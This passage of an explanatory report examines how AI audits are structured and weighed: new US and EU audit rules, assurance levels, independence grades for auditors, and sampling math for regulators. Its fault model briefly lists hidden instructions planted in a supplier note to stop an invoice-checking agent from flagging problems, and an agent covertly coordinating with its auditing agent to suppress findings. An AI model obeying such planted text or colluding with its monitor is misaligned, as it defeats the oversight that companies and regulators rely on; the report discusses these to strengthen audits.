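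The developer sends its report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance. Such an evaluation would earn Ghanem and Al-Bander's highest grade, because the developer would not choose the evaluator.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

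Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The rule covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

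The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe the method, the information reviewed, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, but must explain them as far as secrecy allows and keep the original.

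These rules prevent a developer from suppressing an unfavourable final report, but not from choosing a lenient auditor or replacing a strict one the next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors, but the act's audit rules do not include one.

The bigger limitation is that the audit tests whether the developer has substantially complied with one section of the act, which mainly requires it to write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risk. If the developer promises one weak test of each new model in its plan and runs that test every time, the auditor can truthfully report compliance, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding that the models are safe. But the same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a careful auditor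 may have to compare what the developer has said about a model with the underlying test results.

California's governor approved two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, and neither changes who has to undergo an audit. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists one of them, SB 813, as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework. The bill provides for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency. Developers can decline to take part, so the absence of an assessment will be weak evidence about a system while few developers volunteer. An assessor's access will depend largely on the requirements for these organisations and on their agreements with developers.

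AB 1405 concerns the registration of AI auditors, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's 2025 version defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law required. If the enacted version kept that definition, its effect will depend on how many laws requiring such audits California passes.

**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports.

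Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This resembles a Type 2 report, with the company deciding what is intended. The accord names no common auditor or test method, though the companies promise to meet regularly to agree on standards.

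A board committee that reads a candid report could do a lot of good, because it can order changes. But a customer or regulator may learn only that an audit took place, or what the company chooses to say about it. The signatories acknowledge that turning the four steps into law may make sense. Such a law would help outsiders more if it also required the company to send them the auditor's conclusions.

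### Why regulators have to rely on others

Having regulators test everything themselves would not be a practical response to PIP. The French regulator would have needed chemists in every implant factory, and similar experts for pacemakers, hip joints and thousands of other devices. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that, with private auditors for AI, governments do not have to supply all the technical expertise and capacity, or keep up with the industry, on their own. Publishing everything would not solve the problem either, because many details are legitimately secret and most readers could not interpret them.

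Suppose a regulator has ten technical staff who each work 200 days a year, and it oversees 12 developers whose audits each take 400 working days. Repeating all the audits would take 4,800 days, more than twice the 2,000 days the staff have. Repeating a random fifth of each audit would take 960 days and leave more than half of their time for investigating complaints and incidents.

Repeating a fifth of the tests is enough to catch a lot of dishonest work. If an auditor invented 10 of 100 test results and the regulator repeats 20 tests chosen at random, the regulator has a 90% chance of repeating at least one of the invented ones. An auditor who knows this has a strong reason to run all the tests. The Gujarat experiment used the same proportion of backchecks, but it also changed how auditors were appointed and paid.

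To rely on others in this way, the regulator must keep enough expertise to repeat the tests, and it needs access to the system and a legal right to use that access. A regulator that receives only redacted reports has none of these, however many auditors the law requires. Repeating tests also can't reveal that they were badly chosen. If an auditor honestly ran 100 tests of a chatbot's website and none of its phone app, a regulator that repeated 20 of them would confirm the results and miss the leaks in the app.

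## Deciding how much assurance a chain gives and when to check directly

A regulator that can repeat only some of its auditors' work has to decide which chains to accept as they are. The reports often come with a label for how much assurance they give, but these labels don't all measure the same thing.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants use two levels of assurance. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines them for subjects other than past financial statements, such as a company's report on its emissions. Both levels concern engagement risk, the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated.

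For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of missing a material misstatement to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the emissions report is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and says only whether anything has come to light that suggests a material misstatement. An auditor might compare quarterly totals for limited assurance but monthly totals for reasonable assurance.

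The IAASB says that the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified, so neither limited nor reasonable assurance corresponds to a probability. Limited assurance only has to increase readers' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential", but it can be almost as high as reasonable assurance. Two limited-assurance reports can therefore differ greatly in value, which is why the standard requires each one to summarise what the auditor did. Reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

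A higher level of assurance doesn't make up for a vague claim. Under the standard, criteria that are unsuitable for limited assurance are also unsuitable for reasonable assurance. For example, if nobody has defined what a "safe" chatbot is, an auditor can't determine whether a particular chatbot is safe by doing more work.

The two levels remain in use. The newer standard for sustainability reports has separate requirements for each, according to acts.co.za's *IAASB Releases ISSA 5000 Extracts for Sustainability Assurance* (2025).

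### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues expand the accountants' two levels into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Access | Duration | Resistance to deception | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of the system through an interface, and a little non-public information about it | Weeks to a few months | Almost none, since auditors largely believe what the company tells them | Already |
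| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the system's internal workings, safety documents, samples of logs, and staff interviews | Months at least | Can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | All models in full, and authority to examine any process or decision | Several years | Can catch most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
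| AAL-4, very high | The whole organisation, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Can catch deliberate deception by a company with large resources | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. They consider neither of the two highest levels feasible yet, and their dates for those levels depend on large investments being made soon.

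Higher assurance levels cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the top two levels cost several million dollars a year.

Whether the extra money is worth spending depends partly on how likely deception is. Suppose 10% of developers with bad systems would hide the faults well enough to fool an AAL-2 auditor. At least 10% of bad systems then pass, so a favourable report has a likelihood ratio of at most 10, however good the tests are. A reader who starts at even odds can reach at most 91% confidence that the system is good. That may be enough for a customer-service chatbot. A reader who needs 99% confidence must either have good reason to think such deception is rarer than 1 in 100 or insist on AAL-3.

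Some auditors have gained much deeper access since January. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six researchers, with company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's publications, but it can still ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. This is more access than AAL-1 requires. But an AAL also depends on what the auditors do with their access, how long they stay and how independent they are, so it is too early to infer a level from the announcement.

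Better access for the auditor doesn't always give the reader more to examine. In an assessment that began before this arrangement, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster, increasing the risks.

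METR's conclusions are probably better evidence than those of an auditor who saw less. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, and outsiders cannot judge who would be right.

### Three grades of independence

The AALs mainly describe how much an auditor examined. Ghanem and Al-Bander use three axes to grade what could have compromised the audit: who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the system, and who could alter the records without anyone noticing.

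| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology they share | Who could alter the records unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators, who review themselves | The same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system |
| 1 | The same managers, through a second team | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The company or its hosting provider |
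| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before an outside witness receives the hashes |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and the auditor has an independent route to the data | Only someone who breaks the protected hardware |

The technology axis matters because many auditors now use AI. If an auditing agent runs on the same model as the system, whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Some of METR's analysis of the Hugging Face attack would get only a 0 or 1 on this axis, because the agents that did that analysis ran on one of the attacking models. If a company won't disclose which models and tools were involved, the grade can be no higher than 1. A person who repeats a check by hand shares no models or tools with the system, so that check can get a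 3.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator gets 3 for control, but if the auditor uses the same model as the system and relies on the system's own account of its actions, it gets 0 for the other two and 0 overall.

The argument for using the minimum is that a high grade on one axis doesn't make up for a low grade on another. Someone who wants an undeserved favourable report only has to exploit one weakness. An auditor under the company's control can sign anything, one that shares the system's blind spots will miss the same faults, and altered records can support any conclusion.

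Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that this rule assumes a 2 for control means about as much protection as a 2 for records, though nobody has calibrated the axes against each other. They also note that splitting one grade on a single axis into two would change some audits' overall grades even if the audits themselves stayed the same. The minimum also discards information, so they want auditors to publish all three grades.

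### How many faults the audits would find

Ghanem and Al-Bander also built a numerical model of an AI agent that checks a company's invoices. Another reviewer then looks for faults that the agent missed. The model has four classes of fault:

- A supplier's note contains hidden instructions that stop the agent from flagging a problem.
- A duplicate invoice has altered payment details.
- An operator rewrites the log afterwards.
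- The agent and an auditing agent covertly coordinate to suppress a finding.

The probability that the audit finds and reports a missed fault is the chance that the reviewer catches it multiplied by the chance that the auditor then reports it. This probability is zero if the records are too weak to show that kind of fault.

Suppose an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. Out of 1,000 faults, the first agent misses 100. The second agent is assumed to miss 90 of these too. It catches nearly all of the other 10, and the team reports 60% of those it catches, so the audit reveals about 6 of the 100 missed faults (5.9% before rounding). This applies to the hidden instructions and the duplicate invoices. The figure is zero for the other two classes, because it is assumed that only tamper-evident records can reveal them.

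| Audit | Grades for control, technology and records | Average over the four classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 3.0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
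| External firm, different technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 83.7% | 77.3% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the 90% and 60% inputs, and nobody has observed these audits finding these faults. The 5.9% result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other inputs they consider plausible, and they warn against quoting such figures as detection rates for real systems. The model also leaves out false alarms, so an auditor who reported every invoice as faulty would get a perfect score.

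The Gujarat experiment gives a reason to doubt the model's assumption that an external firm paid by the company reports 90% of the faults it catches. When the plants in Gujarat paid their auditors, the auditors reported at most 12% of the plants that were over the particulate limit, though this was probably partly because some auditors never took the measurements. If external firms reported only 12% of the faults they caught, the average in the last row would fall from 83.7% to about 11%. Changing who controls the auditor could therefore help far more than the model predicts.

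The zeros are more reliable than the other figures because they depend only on what the logs can show, not on how often the second agent errs or the team stays silent.

### When to take the minimum and when to multiply

The minimum rule seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, which multiplied the three links' gaps of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.88. The smallest of these is 0.65, but the certificate's gap was only 0.43. Using the minimum would have overestimated the certificate's gap because each link adds its own mistakes, even if nobody tries to cheat.

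The two rules apply to different questions. Suppose three safeguards protect an audit and would withstand an attack 95%, 90% and 60% of the time, respectively.

If an audit depends on three links that hold up under attack 95%, 90% and 60% of the time, a dishonest developer who can attack only one will choose the weakest. The audit then survives 60% of the time, the minimum of the three rates. If all three links come under attack and their failures are independent, the audit survives with the product of the rates, 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 51%.

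If the failures are related, the chance that all three safeguards hold can be anywhere from 45% to 60%. It is 60% if the stronger safeguards fail only when the weakest one does, perhaps because one corrupt manager controls all three. It is 45% if no two ever fail together, because the failure rates of 5%, 10% and 40% then add up to 55%.

The minimum also suits grades such as 0 to 3, which only rank audits, so multiplying a 2 by a 3 doesn't give a meaningful quantity. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared several rules across all 64 combinations of grades in their model, measuring an audit's true strength by the worst class of fault. Averaging the three grades overstated that strength in 92% of cases. The minimum overstated it in 27% and understated it in 23%, while the product overstated it in 16% and understated it in 34%. They prefer the minimum because it identifies the weakest axis and, of the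 rules that seldom overstate, understates least often.

For a chain with known error rates, a reader can use both rules. If the lowest likelihood ratio of any link is too low for the decision, the reader can stop there. Otherwise, the reader has to do the full calculation.

### When the chain is not enough

How much support a decision needs depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose approving a bad system would do nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one. At a 90% probability that the system is good, approving and rejecting have the same expected harm, since 10% × 9 equals 90% × 1. A regulator should therefore approve only if the probability is above 90%. If the regulator starts at even odds, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of more than 9 to reach that level.

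The reader then compares the required ratio with the chain.

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| The chain's ratio is high enough | Rely on the chain |
| The chain's ratio is too low, but every link's own ratio is above the requirement | Try to reduce mistakes at the links |
| Some link's own ratio is too low | Check directly, in a way that avoids that link |

A regulator can easily check in the wrong place. In the worked chain, a regulator who rereads the logs and finds that the auditor made no mistakes can reach a probability of only 76%. To go higher, the regulator needs evidence from outside the logs, such as its own tests of the system.

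Repeating part of someone else's work is a normal assurance procedure. The IAASB lists "re-performance" as an assurance technique, and AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal tests to verify that the company ran them as described. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, a third party can regrade a sample of the records and repeat a sample of the auditor's tests.

Brundage and colleagues think that when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, auditors should draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do. A reader without access can also approve a narrower use, for which a mistake would do less harm and a lower probability is enough.

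### How many records to check

Suppose a regulator picks 30 of an auditor's test records at random, repeats the tests, and gets the same result every time. If 10% of all the records were wrong, each pick would have a 90% chance of being sound, so the chance of 30 sound records in a row would be:

```
0.90^30 = 0.042, or about 4%
```

The regulator can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 10% of the records are wrong. To rule out a 5% error rate with similar confidence, the regulator needs 59 sound records, since 0.95^59 is about 5%.

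| Error rate to rule out | Records to check, all sound | Chance of missing that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 4% |
| 5% | 59 | 5% |
| 1% | 299 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5% |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives roughly the right number of records to check. The total number of records hardly matters when it is large, so checking 59 is enough whether the auditor has 10,000 records or a million.

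The 4% is the probability that the check would miss the problem if a tenth of the records were wrong, not the probability that a tenth of them are wrong. To estimate how likely the problem is, the reader still needs a starting probability and a likelihood ratio.

The calculation works only if the regulator selects the records at random from a complete list after the auditor has finalized them. An auditor who chooses which 30 records to send can choose 30 sound ones. The regulator must also repeat the tests, because rereading the auditor's scores would not reveal invented results.

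A regulator should decide in advance how many errors to tolerate. If it allows one error, it must check 93 records instead of 59 to rule out a 5% error rate with the same confidence. Tolerating none can be harsh, since an auditor with an error rate of only 1% would fail a check of 59 records 45% of the time.

Random samples are much less useful for assessing rare or deliberate harm. They estimate how often something goes wrong in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for a request that works. Checking a claim that a model can't help anyone build a weapon requires testers who try hard to make it do so. Every sample also covers only the situations it came from. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to make sure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the tests.

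### One regulator's decision

A consumer regulator must decide whether a retailer may use a chatbot to handle complaints. The regulator mainly worries that a customer will report an injury from a product and no staff member will hear about it. The figures in this example are invented.

The regulator writes down the claim: "As of 1 November 2026, version 4.2 of the chatbot, on the website and in the phone app, alerts staff to more than 95% of English-language messages that report an injury." It judges that a wrong approval would be nine times as harmful as a wrong refusal, so to approve the chatbot it must be more than 90% confident that the claim is true. About half of similar chatbots meet such a claim, so the regulator starts at even odds and needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 9.

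The regulator holds a certificate based on an auditor's report, which is based on the developer's logs. The regulator assumes the error rates from the worked example. The developer states, under a legal duty to be truthful, that it commissioned only one audit and could not change the auditor's conclusions, so the regulator doesn't need to correct for discarded reports.

The audit gave limited assurance and corresponds to AAL-1. Its independence grade is 2 for control, because the developer paid an outside firm, and 1 for records, because no outside party witnessed the logs. The auditor used an AI model to read the logs but didn't disclose which one, so the grade for technology is at most 1. The regulator can use these labels to see what to worry about, but not to work out how probable the claim is.

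The certificate gives a probability of 66%, and no audit of the same logs could raise it above 76%. The regulator therefore decides to test the chatbot.

For the check, the regulator's staff draw 59 injury reports at random from its complaint files, change the personal details, and send them to the chatbot through ordinary customer accounts. They send 47 through the website and 12 through the app, in proportion to customers' use of each. The retailer then has to show which messages reached its own staff, and all 59 did.

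If the chatbot missed 5% of such messages, it would have a 4.8% chance of missing none of the 59, and a lower chance if it missed more. The regulator thinks a chatbot that meets the claim would typically miss about 1 message in 200, which would give it a 74% chance of missing none. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 0.744 ÷ 0.0485, or 15.3.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
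|---|---|---|
| The certificate | 1.91 | 66% |
| The 59 messages | 15.3 | 94% |
| Both, if their errors are unrelated | 29.2 | 97% |

The messages alone are enough for approval. If the auditor later withdraws the report, the regulator can keep its decision unless the reason for the withdrawal counts against the chatbot itself.

If one message had failed to reach staff, the ratio for the messages would have been only about 1.5. Together with the certificate, this would have left the probability at 74%. The regulator could then have sent more messages, and another 26 successes would have brought the probability above 90%.

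The regulator approves the chatbot for six months, or until the developer changes the model, its filters or the alert system. It still has to tell readers that the 12 messages sent through the app can't rule out a failure rate there of up to 22%, and that it never checked whether the logs were complete.

A good verdict keeps such points separate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who summarised this as "METR agrees with Anthropic" would omit the disagreement. The regulator likewise puts both halves of its finding into one sentence, so that nobody can easily quote the first without the second:

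> "Our test of 59 messages showed that version 4.2 very probably alerts staff to more than 95% of English-language injury reports across the website and app together. It did not show how reliable the app is by itself, how the chatbot handles other languages, or whether the developer's logs are complete."
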